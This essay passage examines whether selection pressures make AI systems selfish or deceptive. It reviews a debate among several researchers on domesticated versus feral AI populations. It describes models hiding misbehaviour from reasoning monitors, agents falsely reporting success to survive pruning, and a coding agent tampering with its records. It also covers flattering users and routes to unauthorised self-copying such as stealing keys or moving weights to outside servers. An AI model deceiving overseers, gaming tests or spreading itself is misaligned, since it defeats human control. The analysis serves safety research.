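Money could connect a trait more directly to copying. If sellers reworded the best-selling prompts and sold the new versions, the prompts would meet all three conditions. An agent that paid for its own compute would be closer to the instances in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, since it could use higher earnings to buy more copies of itself without an operator ranking the agents. The traits that spread among such agents would depend on what customers could check before paying.

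### The argument that competition makes AI selfish

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition of this kind will produce selfish AI. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, set out the argument before criticising it:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection.
2. Companies and governments will hand more decisions to the most effective agents in order to beat their rivals.
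3. The most effective agents will tend to deceive, seek power and have weak moral constraints.
4. Natural selection favours altruism only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or when others return favours. These are unlikely to apply to AI systems far more capable than humans.

*Darwin's LLMs* likewise argues that selection shapes AI whatever its developers intend.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. But a population can meet those conditions whether or not humans do the selecting. Selfishness is common in nature because animals compete for survival without anybody choosing among them. Dog breeders, by contrast, killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became gentle. Boudry and Friederich call a population *domesticated* if humans control its reproduction, and *feral* if it escapes that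 control. Today's AI systems are domesticated in this sense, but that doesn't make them safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that commercial competition can improve safety. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safe flights and regulators demanded them. Nuclear power became safer too, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and its developers understand much less about how it works. They think these differences make accidents more likely but don't give selfish systems an advantage.

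Laying hens are a harder case for this argument than dogs. People controlled the hens' breeding and wanted eggs, not violence. Yet survival in shared cages fell when breeders selected individual birds and rose when Muir selected whole families. Human control alone therefore didn't determine whether the birds harmed one another; that also depended on what the breeder measured.

The hens also support part of Boudry and Friederich's case, because a breeder who noticed the problem could correct it. Dead hens are easy to count, but an operator may not notice when agents stop checking their work or start using up a shared budget. People also designed the rule under which accuracy collapsed in the simulated market.

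### Deception under human control

An AI might behave well only while people are deciding which systems to copy. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system hiding selfish aims must already have them, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good answer to the worry about deliberate deception, but selection can also favour misleading behaviour in agents that have no aims. In Avida, for example, organisms evolved to copy slowly only during Ofria's test. Ofria had incomplete control over copying, since the organisms copied themselves, but removing those that failed the test worked much like pruning.

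In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that evolution can produce deception without any intention to deceive. Showing that this has happened in AI would require evidence that deceptive agents had outcompeted honest ones over many generations because of inherited differences. None of the deployed systems described above provides such evidence. Boudry expects deception to die out because AI companies retrain models that deceive. As evidence, the essay cites the policy writer Will Rinehart's observation that newer models do better on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

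But retraining can only target deception that developers detect. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment that penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving, but their reasoning no longer showed it. Better results on alignment tests could therefore reflect better behaviour or only a greater ability to pass the tests. The experiment used reinforcement learning rather than selection among copies, but pruning copies by the same test would have the same weakness.

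Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, adds that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. This is reasonable for a chatbot that nobody forks or prunes for its answers, but it doesn't hold for agents that an operator forks by score. Suppose a prompt encourages agents to report success even when they have failed, and this raises their chance of surviving each cut from 50 to 55 per cent. The prompt then has a 10 per cent relative advantage and tends to spread, even if none of the agents wants copies of itself.

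### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a distinction similar to Boudry and Friederich's in their 2026 article *Evolvable AI*. In "breeder" scenarios, humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They expect cheating, parasitism and manipulation in ecosystems, as happened in Tierra. Such behaviour doesn't require high intelligence. In its announcement *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects.

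Müller and colleagues also doubt that breeding AI is as safe as breeding animals. Breeders chose animals for traits like milk yield, which have little to do with how easily people can control the animals, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it evade control. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control.

Chess programs are a poor comparison by Boudry and Friederich's own account. They note that a chess program has no information about what it is or how people trained it, and that developers have strong incentives to build systems that do. A chess program also can't edit the record of its games, whereas a coding agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine tampered with its own records. Boudry is right that the system was still breeding agents, because humans had chosen the tests that decided which ones reproduced.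 However, an agent that is better at writing code also has more ways to pass such a test without doing what its designers wanted.

Another disagreement is about what breeders can learn from testing. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (*Reply to Boudry*, 2026) argue that people will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry agrees that this is a risk but points out that animal breeders worked the same way for thousands of years.

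The problem is more serious for AI than for dogs because a developer can make thousands of exact copies of a dangerous agent before discovering the danger. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent fails catastrophically in fewer than one task in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. If 10,000 copies of that agent each did 100 tasks, they could still average up to 100 catastrophic failures in total.

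### Many people choosing at once

Anyone can download and change models with open weights, so these models have no single breeder. Müller and colleagues therefore think the models' development looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. A company may select for obedience, but a social media platform may then prefer agents that hold people's attention, and criminals may prefer agents that are good at hacking.

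Boudry counters that thousands of people with different preferences also bred the many varieties of dogs and crops. Their differing choices made it less likely that one type would take over. Any harm from agents that criminals selected would come from human intentions, not blind evolution.

Operators' different preferences protect variety, as separate limited resources did in Avida, but the preferences they share push every population the same way. Suppose one operator wants legal advice, another wants software and a third wants advertisements, and all three allocate compute by success per token. An agent that skips an unscored safety check then has an advantage with all of them. A trait spreads the same way whether the people who selected it had good or bad intentions, although their intentions matter for deciding who is responsible.

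Boudry and Friederich have another reason to think that natural selection will be less important in AI. Developers and AI systems can copy useful features from one another, so a feature doesn't need to spread through the descendants of the system that first had it. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this sharing to bacteria acquiring genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. The bacterial example suggests that sharing may speed up adaptation. Sharing weakens competition between whole agents because the losers can adopt the winners' features, but the features can still compete with one another. A useful set of instructions could spread through every lineage in a fleet without changing how many copies each lineage has.

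### Selection for pleasing people

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich but identifies a different danger. Because people select AI for usefulness, it becomes submissive and flatters its users instead of trying to dominate them. Such a system could confirm the beliefs of people who are already out of touch with reality and make them more extreme.

This fits GPT-4o better than a theory of selfish AI does. Users who asked for the model's return were responding to how it treated them, and their complaints kept it running. But an answer can please a user without being useful. Users can easily tell whether an answer is pleasant but often can't tell whether it is correct, so selection by users may reward pleasantness more reliably than correctness.

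A flattering model is unselfish in the ordinary sense, because it puts the user first, but selfish in the evolutionary sense if flattery gains it more copies at the user's expense. Boudry and Friederich consider the evolutionary sense misleading for domesticated systems. They compare it to saying that cocker spaniel genes manipulate people by making the dogs cute. They are right that the word adds nothing to the explanation, but such flattery harms the user whether or not it is called selfish.

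### Agents that copy themselves without permission

All these authors agree that AI systems competing and reproducing in the wild could be dangerous, but they disagree about how close this is. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, including one in which the systems broke into other computers. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this ability didn't evolve, but argue that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible.

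Evolution requires more than self-copying. The copies must differ in something they pass on, such as a prompt, and they must appear faster than they disappear. According to Crawley and Tanaka, agents could add to their numbers by stealing the access keys that let customers run a company's model, installing an open-weight model on hacked computers, moving their own weights to an outside server, or recruiting agents that are already running. Recruits need not inherit anything from the agents that recruited them, so a population could grow dangerously large without evolving.

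According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help systems to escape, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Whether this applies to agents depends on which other agents they compete with. If a company shuts down 90 per cent of the agents that copy themselves without permission, a new variant with a 45 per cent risk of being shut down is 5.5 times as likely to survive as the other rule-breakers. But agents that follow the rules always survive, so the variant overtakes them only if breaking the rules makes it multiply more than 1.8 times as fast as they do.

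In a closed data centre with a fixed number of slots, copying without permission may bring no such gain. On the open internet, every self-copying agent would be a target, and the comparison with antibiotics would fit well. Müller and colleagues conclude that humans must have complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

Boudry thinks that AI systems will probably go feral at some point but doesn't expect this to end the world. He compares them to computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with security software for decades without a permanent winner. Well-behaved AI could help hunt down feral systems. Parasites also rarely wipe out their hosts, though Boudry mentions that human hunters did drive several species of large animals to extinction.

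The record of computer viruses is only partly reassuring. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that most viruses have no source of variation, so they spread without evolving. People write most of the improvements. An agent that could rewrite its own methods might improve faster, so defenders can't rely on past experience with programs that don't change on their own.

Boudry and Friederich also suggest that highly intelligent AI would plan its own evolution, so even a feral population might not be subject to blind selection. But planning doesn't end selection. In Harris's model, programs design their own successors, and lineages whose designs gain the most compute displace the others. If agents differed in what they planned for, those that planned for growth would tend to become more common.

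Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about how much people should restrict AI while the danger remains uncertain. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious harm. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm, and blames it for deaths from air pollution where people rejected nuclear power. The disagreement has little practical effect for agents that copy themselves in the wild, because Boudry supports a ban on releasing them. It matters more for agents that companies copy and prune under their own control, where a broad ban would also block useful work.

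Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators measure how capable a system is of evolving before deciding what controls it needs. This means examining the setup around a model as well as the model itself. For a fleet of forks, an operator could record each instance's parent, inherited prompt and files, compute use, score and reason for stopping. These records would show whether some types of instance leave more descendants and whether their traits persist in the forks. The operator could also use the records to compare the changes with those in a small group of instances that it forks and prunes at random.
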